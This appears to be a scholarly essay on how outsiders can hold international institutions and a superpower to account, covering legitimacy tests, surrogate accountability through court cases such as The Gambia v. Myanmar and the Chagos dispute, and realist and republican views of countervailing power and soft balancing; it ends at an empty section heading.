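Outsiders who rely on international institutions need to know which ones deserve support. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a test for bodies such as the WTO, the IMF and the Security Council. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, even if it is not fully just. People disagree about what justice requires, and the world can hardly become more just without institutions that work, so withholding support from every imperfect institution would make justice harder to achieve.

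Buchanan and Keohane reject three simpler tests of legitimacy. The consent of all states is not enough, because many governments abuse their own people and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is better, but a weak democracy has little choice but to join the WTO, so its agreement is not really voluntary. Many of the people affected also live in countries that are not democratic, and democratic governments are supposed to respond to their own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane regard the third test, global democracy, as out of reach for the foreseeable future.

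Their own test combines several conditions. Democracies that respect their citizens' rights should continue to consent to the institution, though not every one of them has to. A democracy waging an unjust war, for instance, could not make a body illegitimate simply by objecting to its efforts to stop the war. The institution must also do reasonably well on three counts:

- *Minimal moral acceptability*: it does not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as those to physical security, liberty and subsistence.
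- *Comparative benefit*: it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- *Integrity*: its conduct broadly matches its own procedures and declared goals.

The UN's Oil-for-Food programme is an example of a failure of integrity. It allowed Iraq, which was under sanctions in the 1990s, to sell oil so that it could buy food and other humanitarian goods. An official inquiry found that more than half of the companies involved had paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Neither the Security Council's overseers nor the Secretary-General's office had followed the UN's own procedures for accountability. Buchanan and Keohane treat none of the three counts as strictly necessary, because an institution that protects basic rights may deserve support despite serious faults if the alternatives are worse.

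Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these conditions, because its staff know far more about it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to justify its controversial policies publicly and give outsiders the information they need to judge it. If it persistently refuses, outsiders may presume the worst, as a buyer would if a used-car seller refused to let a mechanic inspect the car. This openness also gives officials a reason to avoid conduct that would look bad if it came out. Campaigners, journalists and researchers each know a little about what the institution does, and officials cannot predict when somebody will combine that information.

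Under the test, a legitimate institution must also let outsiders challenge whom it answers to and by what standards, and must be able to change both. Buchanan and Keohane think the World Bank's accountability to its largest donors may help perpetuate its faults. Through such challenges, the Bank might eventually have to answer to a farmer displaced by a dam, even if it originally did not.

The test applies to institutions, however, and a powerful state can fail every part of it without losing anything. Buchanan and Keohane expect campaigners and researchers across the world to do most of the monitoring, and national legislatures to impose most of the sanctions. If a superpower causes the harm, the legislature best placed to punish it is usually its own. Foreigners can supply the evidence, but the superpower's citizens and their representatives decide whether to act on it.

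### Who gets to use the tools

Grant and Keohane accept the most serious objection to their approach, that people need power to hold the powerful to account. Small, poor countries have little power. Their citizens have even less, and many cannot vote even at home. The world has no ombudsman and no system for suing over cross-border harm, so nothing ensures that the worst abuses get the most attention. Keohane admits that he has no morally satisfactory solution to these failures, because they come from inequalities of power that no academic formula can remove.

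These inequalities would hamper any scheme, including a world assembly. Grant and Keohane argue that standards, information and sanctions all exist to some extent already, and that each could be improved alongside the others. They think information is the easiest to improve, because publishing has become cheap. Sanctions are the weak point, because only the powerful can impose them. This is a reasonable defence of modest reform, but such reform has serious limits against superpowers. Better evidence helps a poor country prove that a superpower has harmed it, but does not help it penalise the superpower.

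Those who hold others to account also have purposes of their own. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that in the 1990s the IMF systematically relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Campaigning groups are often closer to the people affected, but MacDonald (2018) points out in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance* that they too may want different things from the people they speak for. As an example of how this can go wrong, Grant and Keohane say that after fierce criticism of its large dams, the World Bank was likely to be very reluctant to build more, even where a dam would have done more good than harm.

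Outsiders may still gain when a holder acts for its own reasons, if its interests happen to match theirs. Sustained pressure has also brought some affected people into the process directly. MacDonald describes how campaigns over two to three decades led the World Bank and similar lenders to disclose more and set up complaints procedures for people harmed by their projects. But these reforms have been very uneven, and some safeguards have gradually been reversed, which MacDonald attributes partly to the fragile power of the coalitions behind them. The lenders were also relatively easy targets, because they need governments' money and some public goodwill.

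The political theorist Michael Goodhart thinks it is a mistake to search for the right accountability holder. In *Democratic Accountability in Global Politics: Norms, not Agents* (2011), he argues that the search carries over an assumption from domestic politics, where a defined people holds its government to account. No such people exists globally, so theorists keep looking for a substitute and never find a convincing one. He wants them to ask instead whether power meets democratic norms. These norms rest on everyone's freedom and equality, and he develops them elsewhere as human rights. Institutions that had to respect those rights would be subject to democratic norms even without direct popular control.

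Goodhart's approach avoids the problem of listing everyone a decision affects, and it changes what counts as success. Investors who punish a government for missing a debt payment may be very effective, but they do nothing for democratic accountability unless their pressure also serves people's freedom and equality. A court that protects foreign detainees does serve democratic accountability, even though the detainees had no part in choosing the judges. For outsiders judging the seven mechanisms, whether each one serves freedom and equality is a better test than whether it involves participation.

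But someone has to apply the norms. A superpower may endorse human rights, deny that it has violated them and refuse to let anyone else judge. Somebody else then has to establish the facts and penalize any violation, which again raises Grant and Keohane's question of who is entitled to do so. Goodhart's argument is more persuasive about which standards should govern the powerful than about how to make them comply.

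Grant and Keohane warn that relying on domestic democracy could also widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because voters at home may favour policies that hurt outsiders. Rich countries are generally more democratic, so their voters have more control over policy. Buchanan and Keohane hope that international institutions can correct some of this bias by protecting basic human rights and bringing foreigners' interests into public debate.

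Keohane also argues that outsiders can influence a powerful democracy through what he calls "ripple effects". When people abroad condemn a policy, its opponents at home gain arguments and moral support. Citizens who do not share the moral objection may still act out of concern for their country's reputation. For example, the American public's reaction to the abuse of prisoners by Americans at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and at Guantánamo Bay was muted, but he believes that stronger reactions abroad kept the issue alive in the United States. Ripple effects depend on citizens being free to hear and repeat foreign criticism, so such criticism would put much less pressure on an equally powerful autocracy.

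## The case for third parties acting on behalf of outsiders

Outsiders who cannot punish a powerful state may get some redress if somebody stronger takes up their case. A government can sue over harm to people who are not its citizens, and a donor can stop paying an organisation that mistreats the people it serves. Political theorists call this surrogate accountability, in which a third party sets the standard, finds the facts or imposes the sanction for people too weak to do so themselves. Outsiders usually have no say in who acts for them or what that party asks for.

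### Why settle for second best

Rubenstein (2007), in *Accountability in an Unequal World*, made the main argument for surrogates. Her standard model of accountability, like Grant and Keohane's definition, requires the power to impose a sanction. Weak people lack that power over strong ones, so on this model they cannot hold the strong accountable. Greater equality would solve the problem, but Rubenstein does not expect inequality to disappear soon. She concludes that people need a second-best form of accountability that works while inequality lasts and keeps as many benefits of the standard form as possible.

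Weak parties struggle to hold powerful ones to account long before punishment is considered. *Democratic Accountability in a 'Demos' Less Global Space* (Dania, 2021) gives the example of a factory worker at a multinational company who is so poor and easy to replace that he never complains. He cannot bargain with the owner over what counts as decent treatment. The owner also controls most of the information about conditions in the factory and has little reason to share it with people who cannot act on it.

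A surrogate can step in at any stage. A campaigning group might negotiate standards with the owner and leave the workers to enforce them. A journalist might find out whether the owner keeps to standards it had agreed with the workers. Or the workers might negotiate the standards and check compliance themselves, then rely on a large customer to cancel its orders when they report a breach. The penalty has to be neither too mild nor too harsh, because, as Dania notes, a powerful actor will treat a very mild one as a cost of doing business, while a very harsh one will discourage it from taking any risks.

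The obvious benefit of a third party is that somebody imposes a penalty. But the people affected may lose the explanation they would otherwise have received. Rubenstein observes that the larger the part these people play in the sanction, the more reason the powerful have to justify their conduct to them. An aid agency that fears only its donors will write its reports for the donors. The people affected also have no way to punish a third party, or surrogate, that fails them. In one of Rubenstein's examples, campaigning groups penalise the World Bank for failing to protect or compensate Chinese peasants harmed by its projects, but the peasants cannot penalise the groups. She grants that surrogates have some advantages of their own, but judges surrogate accountability usually inferior to the standard kind.

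However, outsiders can rarely hold a superpower to account in the standard way. Without a surrogate, they usually can't hold it to account at all, so the inferiority of surrogates matters less than whether a bad one could leave them worse off.

### What makes a good surrogate

Rubenstein judges surrogates by how well they substitute for the people they act for. The test is whether a surrogate insists on the standards those people would have wanted, and how closely it matches the information they would have gathered and the sanction they would have imposed. A surrogate can do well on this test even if nobody elected or authorised it.

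Dovi's *Accountability as Resistance* retells a hard case that Rubenstein took from West Africa, where some aid workers obtained sex from refugees in exchange for food. One woman told investigators that if she named the man, he would lose his job and she could not feed her child or herself. If the agency fires him, it enforces a standard she rejects, and Rubenstein thinks we cannot easily call that accountability to her. The agency may still be right to fire him, because he is exploiting her hunger and may do the same to others. But it would be acting on its own view of what is right, and it would owe her another source of food.

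Surrogates often depart in more ordinary ways from the wishes of the people they act for. In *Accountability-by-proxy in transnational non-state governance* (2012), Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald studied private schemes that set labour standards in poorer countries. In most of them, consumers and activists hold the managers to account on behalf of the workers. The two political scientists call this proxy accountability and use it to explain why workers and their communities sometimes do not welcome what the schemes do for them.

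Rugmark, for example, tried to end child labour in carpet-making in India, Pakistan and Nepal, but had no clear process for consulting the children or their parents. *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?* (Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald, 2016) reports that many parents were sceptical of bans and inspections, and wanted free schools where the teachers turned up and the children got food, clothes and books. Rugmark India spent about half of its licence income on monitoring and administration. Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald think parents in charge of the scheme would have spent far more of it on schooling and on replacing lost wages. They are probably right about the parents, but the parents were also surrogates, since the children's interests could differ from those of a family that needed their earnings.

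Fairtrade International gave its producers' delegates four of the 13 seats on its board, which was enough for them to win a higher minimum price for coffee that some managers in consuming countries had at first opposed. Participation also affects which abuses come to light. The political scientist Mark Anner analysed all 805 factory audits that the Fair Labor Association, another such scheme, carried out between 2002 and 2010. Freedom of association, which includes the right to form a union, accounted for only 5% of the violations auditors found but a third of the complaints third parties brought to the association. Inspectors who visit for a day can measure a fire exit more easily than they can find out whether workers are afraid to organise.

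Rubenstein, in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), would judge campaigning groups by whether they misuse their power. Critics tend to ask who elected these groups, which she thinks is largely irrelevant. Most of the groups deny that they represent anybody, and a group can always escape the charge of representing people badly by saying it was only giving its expert opinion.

Rubenstein's main example is a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010. It required companies to show that any minerals they used from the Democratic Republic of Congo had not contributed to the conflict there. Two Western campaigning groups, Enough and Global Witness, helped write it. Congolese activists and outside academics warned that mining companies would leave rather than comply, and that tens of thousands of miners would lose their work. Rubenstein thinks this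 largely happened, though Enough disputes it.

Rubenstein lists four ways in which groups misuse power. The most serious is to damage the basic interests of poor people. Groups can also push aside people with a better claim to speak, or gain the ability to interfere in people's lives without having to consider their wishes. The mildest misuse is to offer local partners poor terms that they accept only because past or present injustice has left them with nothing better. Even if the minerals law had worked, she argues, Enough and Global Witness would have misused their power by helping to drown out Congolese voices.

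Rubenstein judges Oxfam more favorably. In 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian groups published an attack on Ghana's health insurance scheme. The World Bank and Ghanaian officials kept calling it Oxfam's work, which may have drawn attention away from the local groups. But Ghanaians debated it openly, and nobody had to accept Oxfam's view. A surrogate is less dangerous when the people it acts for can contradict it in public. Rubenstein suspects that some of this reasoning applies to other kinds of actors. It seems especially relevant to governments, which have more power than Oxfam and more interests of their own.

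### States that sue over harm to others

Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between governments. In 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, sued Myanmar there over its army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, although no Gambian had suffered. Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees, could not bring the case because it had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction over genocide disputes. The Court let The Gambia proceed in 2022, reasoning that every party to the Genocide Convention has a legal interest in the others keeping to it.

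On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, as The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026) reports. It was the first time they had found a state responsible for committing that crime. The Gambia did well as a surrogate by Rubenstein's test. Its delegation, as listed in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), included members of the Free Rohingya Coalition and the Burmese Rohingya Organisation UK. Other third parties supplied facts, and the judges examined reports by two UN investigative bodies at length alongside witness testimony. The judgment has a separate passage on Myanmar's failure to co-operate.

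The Rohingya now have an authoritative finding that they could not have obtained themselves, but no sanction has followed yet. The judges have still to settle reparations, and the Rohingya have so far received no compensation. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to the AFP news agency report *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). The International Commission of Jurists, a legal human rights group, welcomed the judgment but insisted that real accountability and reparations must come next, in a statement by Velez, *Myanmar* (2026).

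South Africa used the same convention to sue Israel in December 2023 over its conduct in Gaza. The Court issued emergency orders in January, March and May 2024. The May order restricted Israel's offensive in Rafah, but Israel, which denies committing genocide, continued it. The judges have not yet ruled on the main accusation, but Rose (2026), in *Top UN court rules Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya*, reported that the Myanmar judgment was expected to have repercussions for Israel.

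Neither defendant is a superpower. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that no other state could sue it under the treaty without its specific consent. In 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany over its support for Israel's campaign, although the United States supplied far more of Israel's weapons. The judges refused to issue emergency orders against Germany.

### Reaching the superpower's partners

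Prisoners of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a similar problem in Europe. At the end of 2003, border officials in Macedonia detained Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, after mistaking him for a terrorist suspect. They held him in a hotel for 23 days and handed him to a CIA team, which beat him at Skopje airport and flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan. The agency released him about four months later.

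The European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over the United States, but it does over Macedonia. In December 2012 it held Macedonia responsible for the CIA's torture of Khaled el-Masri at Skopje airport, as well as for his detention. It awarded him €60,000, and the Macedonian government apologised in 2018. In July 2014 the same court ruled against Poland for hosting a secret CIA prison that had held Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi accused of organising the bombing of an American warship. Al-Nashiri won a similar case against Romania in 2018.

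These prisoners brought their own claims, so they had more control than the Rohingya. But al-Nashiri, held at Guantánamo Bay, could not speak freely to the judges, who relied heavily on what European investigators and journalists had discovered. The judgment against Poland required it to seek American assurances that he would not be executed. The United States did not give them, and more than a decade later he was still at Guantánamo facing a capital charge. The awards were small enough for a government to treat as a cost of helping an ally, but the public finding of complicity in torture may deter future hosts more than the money does.

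Courts do not always hold a powerful state's partners responsible for helping it. Signals that control American drones over Yemen pass through a relay station at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. Two Yemenis whose relatives died in a 2012 strike asked German courts to make the German government do more to ensure that the United States obeyed international law. An appeal court partly agreed in 2019, but a higher court overturned that decision in 2020.

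The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the two men in July 2025, ending the case. It accepted that Germany may owe protection even to foreigners abroad if the threat has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The judges did not decide whether the first condition was met. They found that the second was not, because the American view of whom the United States may lawfully target was not clearly indefensible. Future claimants can rely on the court's principle, but they will need strong evidence about secret operations.

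Belgium had tried to reach powerful officials directly. A 1993 law, widened in 1999, let people start criminal cases in Belgium over atrocities anywhere in the world, even if the case had no link to Belgium. In 2001 a Brussels jury convicted four Rwandans under it for their part in the 1994 genocide. In 2003 Iraqis filed a complaint against former president George H. W. Bush and other Americans over a bombing in the 1991 Gulf War, and others later accused the general who had led that year's invasion of Iraq. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, responded in June by threatening to withhold money for NATO's new headquarters in Brussels and questioning whether American officials could safely attend meetings there. Belgium repealed the law in August. The United States has since gone further against the International Criminal Court, imposing sanctions on its officials.

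The Belgian law did succeed against Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. Chadian victims had complained to Belgian prosecutors in 2000, and their case survived the repeal. Belgium then sued Senegal, where Habré was living, for failing to prosecute or extradite him. It won in 2012, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. Belgium pursued Habré, a deposed African leader, for years, but it gave way within months when the accused were American.

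In all these cases, surrogates found it easier to hold states that worked with the United States to account than the United States itself. European governments have accepted courts that Washington has not. They also supply the United States with airfields, bases and intelligence, and a ruling against one of them could make that help harder to obtain. This gives outsiders some indirect leverage while the powerful state needs its partners. But a partner usually depends on the powerful state too, and may worry more about angering it than about losing in court.

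### The Chagos islanders and their surrogate

Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Between 1968 and 1973, British officials removed the whole population, some 1,500 to 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. Most of the exiles ended up poor in Mauritius or the Seychelles. They fought for decades in the British courts and won a right to return to the outer islands in 2000. The government took that right away in 2004, and Britain's highest court upheld the decision by three votes to two in 2008.

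Mauritius, unlike the islanders, was able to persuade the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion. In 2019 the judges advised by 13 votes to one that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 116 votes to six.

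But Mauritius was pursuing its own claim to territory, and the exiles mainly wanted to go home. The two aims overlapped for much of the process. Mauritius included Chagossians in its delegation to the Court, and one of them, Liseby Elysé, gave a recorded statement about her deportation that was among the most memorable parts of the hearing. The difference mattered more when Britain and Mauritius began to negotiate, because the islanders had no seat of their own in the talks.

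The two governments signed a treaty in May 2025. Mauritius would get sovereignty, and Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years so that the base could stay. Mauritius could resettle people on the other islands but did not have to, and Diego Garcia would remain closed to resettlement. Britain promised £40 million for a Chagossian trust fund, and Mauritius would decide how to spend it. On the morning of the signing, two women born on Diego Garcia got a court order blocking it, but a judge lifted the order within hours.

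Chagossians disagreed about the deal. The Chagos Refugees Group, based in Mauritius, supported it as the best hope of return. Many others, especially in Britain, said that both governments had excluded them, and some did not want Mauritian rule. By Rubenstein's test, Mauritius was a good surrogate in court, where it helped to establish a wrong that Britain had long denied. It was a much worse one in the negotiations, where it traded away access to the island that many exiles came from in return for something that mattered more to Mauritius. This also looks like the displacement that Rubenstein criticised in the Congo case, though Britain deserves at least as much of the blame, since it could have included the islanders in the talks.

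The treaty has not come into force. Timothy Walker explains in the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) that the necessary legislation did not pass in the British Parliament and the United States withdrew its support. Washington had quarrelled with London over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to allow offensive operations against Iran from Diego Garcia. On 23 September 2026, the British defence secretary, Wes Streeting, acknowledged that the agreement could not go ahead without American backing. Walker argues that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers by offering the 99-year lease.

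Mauritius had won its argument against Britain, but the United States, which most wanted the base, had never been the target of that legal challenge. Meanwhile, the exiled Chagossians are dying. In the Grenada Chronicle's *UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays* (2026), a Chagossian in Mauritius described a funeral where mourners scattered Chagos sand in the tomb of an elder who had hoped to die on the islands.

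In early November the British and Mauritian prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Mauritius insists on taking part in any talks about the base, as Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* (2026) reports. Many Chagossians have long demanded to take part too.

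## The case that only countervailing power restrains a state

Sceptics about accountability believe that courts and critics can embarrass a powerful state, but that only countervailing power restrains it. By this they mean the ability of others to seriously harm the state's interests or deny it what it needs. They would have expected the Chagos treaty to stall once the United States turned against it.

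Keohane wrote that a critic might call it a category mistake to speak of accountability in world politics, since only the balance of power or economic pressure limits abuses. He partly agreed. Al-Qaeda, for example, could not answer to its potential victims because it did not share values or even a common moral language with them. But he replied that established procedures for accountability restrain power regularly, without the enormous cost of coercion, and so are better wherever they are feasible. A superpower can make them unfeasible by staying out, however, so Keohane conceded that such states seemed virtually immune to accountability.

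Two schools of thought build on this weakness. Realists in international relations claim that states hold back only when somebody can hurt them. Republican philosophers, who are unrelated to the American party, claim that people who depend on a powerful state's goodwill are unfree even when it treats them well.

### The realist argument

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the modern realist theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No authority stands above states, so each has to see to its own survival. A prudent government watches what other states can do more closely than what they promise, because a friendly neighbour may change its mind and nobody will enforce the promise. When one state grows too strong, others build up their own forces or ally against it. Realists call this balancing, and it doesn't require states to agree on any standard of conduct.

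John Mearsheimer, another American realist, is gloomier. His book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) argues that great powers seek as much power as they can get, because dominance is the best protection. He had argued earlier that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. If so, a ruling against a superpower matters only if a powerful state backs it.

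Belgium's repeal of its atrocities law under American pressure fits the realist account. Realism can also explain the WTO's successes, since its members can damage one another's trade. But it can explain obedience too easily, because one can nearly always find some harm that a government might have feared. A fairer test would use a state that others could do little to hurt.

### The republican argument

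The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived the republican idea of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). He holds that you are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere in your life at will, even if they never use it. He calls this domination, and his standard case is the slave of a kindly master. In a later book he used Nora, from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. She can do almost anything she likes, but only because her husband allows it, and law and custom would let him stop. Pettit has since applied the idea to countries. A weak state that a strong one happens to leave alone may be in Nora's position.

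James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, warned in the *Federalist* essays of 1788 against relying on "parchment barriers", written limits with nothing to enforce them. He argued that each branch of government needed both the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that citizens would not have to rely on their rulers' virtue. Pettit goes further, arguing that people who rely on their rulers' virtue are dominated even if those rulers turn out to be virtuous.

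History can count against the realist claim in a way that it cannot count against the republican one, which depends on whether Pettit is right about freedom. If a superpower without rivals treated foreigners impeccably for fifty years, that would be a serious anomaly for realists but not for republicans, who would say that the foreigners had been at the superpower's mercy throughout. If a rival's missiles kept the superpower in check, realists would not be surprised, but republicans would ask what had happened to people in small countries whom neither side cared to protect.

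The two schools also differ over remedies. Pettit prefers setting up a legal authority that protects both parties to giving the weaker party enough power to defend itself. A republican could therefore be content with courts and no balance of forces, provided that the strong could not ignore the courts at will, but a superpower usually can ignore them.

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that a large enough group could band together and overpower anybody, so everyone depends on the goodwill of others whatever the institutions. Defenders of Pettit answer that an unorganised crowd of possible conspirators is not an agent and so dominates nobody. This answer works better for crowds than for governments, which form alliances all the time. A coalition strong enough to restrain a superpower could also bully a small country, so countervailing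 power can reduce domination but seems unable to abolish it.

### Why no coalition formed after 1991

The Soviet Union's collapse provided the nearest thing to a test of realism. Brooks and Wohlforth's *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) describes how Russia's decline then accelerated, Japan stagnated, and the United States enjoyed one of its longest economic expansions. By 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending. Waltz expected other states to balance against it eventually, though his theory could not predict when. They did not form an alliance against it or even raise their defence budgets much. Christopher Layne, a realist who had predicted in 1993 that new great powers would soon rise, later admitted he had been wrong but still defended the logic behind his forecast.

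In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued that American predominance would be durable and peaceful. The United States led in every kind of power, and two oceans separated it from the other great powers. Past coalitions had formed against states such as Napoleon's France, whose armies could march into neighbouring countries. An alliance is a poor substitute for a single strong state, because its members must agree on who will pay and who will fight. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this order was that the United States might lose interest in running it.

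T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), put more weight on what other governments feared. None of the major powers expected the United States to conquer it, and several had nuclear weapons. Washington had also been careful not to back separatists in China, India or Russia, and the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had shown that even superpowers could not hold down a hostile population for long. Trade with the United States also gave these governments a reason not to start an arms race.

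Even without a coalition against it, the United States faced countervailing power that could explain its restraint. Throughout the years after the Cold War, Russia could have destroyed American cities, and China could have hit some of them. The states that the United States did bomb or invade, such as Serbia and Iraq, had no such deterrent. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), disputed Wohlforth's claim that a world with one superpower is peaceful, and counted the United States at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. The great powers were at peace with one another, but weaker countries were less safe.

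### Balancing without weapons

Some scholars thought that balancing had begun in a milder form. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, defined soft balancing as measures that do not directly challenge American military strength but "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. States can deny the United States the use of their territory, use international institutions to delay its plans, shift trade away from it, or show that they are ready to resist together. Pape warned that if Washington kept attacking countries that posed no observable threat, soft balancing could become the basis for military balancing.

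Paul's first case is Kosovo. In 1999 Russia and China kept the UN Security Council from approving NATO's war against Serbia, and NATO attacked anyway. Two days into the bombing, the Council voted 12 to three against their resolution demanding a halt. Russia had more influence on the peace. Its envoy helped persuade the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms, and some 3,600 Russian troops joined the peacekeeping force under their own commanders. NATO could win the air war without Russia, but Russian help made the war easier to end.

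Weaker states have sometimes achieved more. *Soft Balancing in the Americas* (Friedman and Long, 2015) describes how Latin American governments tried to stop frequent US interventions between 1898 and 1936 by building international norms against them. *Soft balancing in the regions* (Paul, He and Wivel, 2025) cites Friedman and Long's finding that American policy on military intervention changed from the 1930s into the 1950s and arguably beyond. No Latin American country could have defeated the United States, so the change is hard to explain if only military force counts. But occupying Haiti and Nicaragua had proved costly, and Washington wanted export markets during the Depression and friends in the hemisphere as war approached. The United States accepted the norm when it had something to gain from honouring it. In 1954 it covertly helped to overthrow Guatemala's government, and in the 1980s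 it armed rebels in Nicaragua, which took it to court.

The League of Nations tried similar methods against Japan, Italy and Germany in the 1930s and failed to restrain them. Paul and his colleagues report seven conditions under which soft balancing is more likely to work, among them a low level of threat, flourishing institutions, close economic ties and a concern for legitimacy. Most of these conditions describe a state that wants to stay on good terms with others, not a government that is bent on conquest and has the means to attempt it.

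### The dispute over Iraq

The best-known attempt at soft balancing came before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. President George W. Bush asked the UN in September 2002 to act against Iraq for failing to disarm. France and Russia resisted wording that would have authorised force, and in November the Security Council unanimously passed a compromise resolution that threatened "serious consequences" and sent in weapons inspectors.

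When the United States, Britain and Spain sought a second Security Council resolution in February 2003, France, Germany and Russia announced that they would block any resolution authorising force. Outside the Council, France and Germany held up NATO planning for the defence of Turkey, which bordered Iraq, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, won the backing of 52 African countries at a summit in Paris. Turkey's parliament then refused to let American troops invade from its territory. More members voted for the deployment than against it, but 19 abstentions left it three votes short under the parliament's rules. Washington and its allies abandoned the second resolution and invaded in March, and Saddam Hussein's government fell within three weeks.

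The opposition did create some difficulties for the United States. An American division that was meant to attack through Turkey had to sail around to Kuwait and missed most of the invasion. Many governments would not send peacekeepers without UN approval, including India, which turned down a request for a full division in July 2003. In June 2004 the United States accepted a resolution that returned partial sovereignty to an Iraqi government, which Paul considers a partial victory for the opponents.

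The costs of the two wars against Iraq give a rough idea of what international backing is worth. The Security Council had authorised the 1991 Gulf War, and allies covered about $54 billion of its cost of roughly $61 billion. American taxpayers bore nearly all of the direct cost of the 2003 war, which the Congressional Research Service put at about $815 billion by 2014. But this comparison overstates the value of international backing. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia paid heavily in 1991 because Iraq had just seized Kuwait and threatened Saudi Arabia, and the second war was expensive mainly because Iraqis fought the occupation for years. Paul thought the insurgency made further wars of this kind less likely, at least for a while. If he was right, armed resistance did more to restrain the United States than the UN votes did.

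Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, doubt that the countries resisting the Iraq war were balancing against the United States. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, was losing an election and needed anti-war voters. Turkish politicians remembered the economic damage of the 1991 war and worried about the Kurds. Russia had a $12 billion oil contract at stake and about $8 billion in Iraqi debts to collect. French officials had discussed sending 15,000 troops. When Chirac learned in January that Bush would invade whatever the inspectors found, French officials proposed a quiet disagreement with no second vote. The showdown happened because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed that vote for domestic political reasons.

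Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this was ordinary bargaining over a policy. In their view, a balancing state feels threatened by American power and wants to reduce it, whereas France wanted a say in how Washington used that power. Paul and his colleagues reply that soft balancing means a concerted, sustained effort to make a threatening policy illegitimate, which is more than everyday friction. Brooks and Wohlforth are more convincing about Germany and Turkey, where domestic politics explains so much. The evidence on France is more mixed, since Chirac openly wanted a world with several centres of power.

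For outsiders, the motives matter less than the penalty. Condoleezza Rice, then Bush's national security adviser, reportedly proposed to "punish France, ignore Germany, and forgive Russia", so the United States was deciding whom to penalise for opposing it. Within two years France and Germany were hurrying to repair relations. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that other states will not compel the United States to show restraint, and that the case for restraint has to rest on America's own long-term interest. Republican political theorists would call this domination, because it leaves restraint to the United States.

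### Why a leading state might bind itself

A superpower's long-term interest may still give outsiders considerable protection. In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry asked what a state should do when a great war leaves it far stronger than all others. It can dominate them, but then it must spend resources watching and coercing them, and its advantage will not last for ever. It can withdraw. Or it can build institutions that limit its own freedom of action in exchange for weaker states' support for the postwar order.

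Ikenberry thinks this bargain is often the leading state's best option. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, and institutions ease both fears, so these states have less reason to resist and the leader has less enforcing to do. Because institutions are hard to dismantle, they may also keep serving the leader's interests after its lead has shrunk. He sees the postwar American order, with NATO and the economic institutions founded in the 1940s, as the fullest example. He adds that an open democracy is a more credible partner because foreigners can see how it reaches decisions and lobby the people who make them.

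America's allies did have latitude. France left NATO's military command in 1966 and stayed safe, whereas the Soviet Union sent tanks into Czechoslovakia two years later over a much smaller act of defiance. But the United States also abandoned commitments when they became expensive. It had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold, and in August 1971 President Richard Nixon stopped the exchanges without consulting those governments. The alliance survived, which suggests that a leading state can break an important rule and keep most of the benefits of the order it leads.

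Martha Finnemore, an American scholar of international norms, argues that power is of little use without legitimacy. In a 2009 article on the social structure of a world with one superpower, she pointed out that force alone is a crude tool. A state that wants others to follow its lead for years without constant threats needs them to accept its right to lead. Only they can grant that acceptance, so the state has to work through institutions and rules they regard as proper, which gives them some power over it. Hypocrisy then harms the state, though Finnemore thinks a leading state can hardly avoid it altogether.

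Both arguments explain why a superpower might behave better than its military strength forces it to, and both depend on its needing others' cooperation. In Ikenberry's argument, the leading state binds itself because governing by force takes a lot of resources. In Finnemore's, it seeks approval because it wants things that force cannot get. The United States clearly needed cooperation in 2005, when Brooks and Wohlforth listed the environment, disease, migration and the world economy among the problems it could not handle without dealing repeatedly with many partners over many years.

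### When cooperation stops paying

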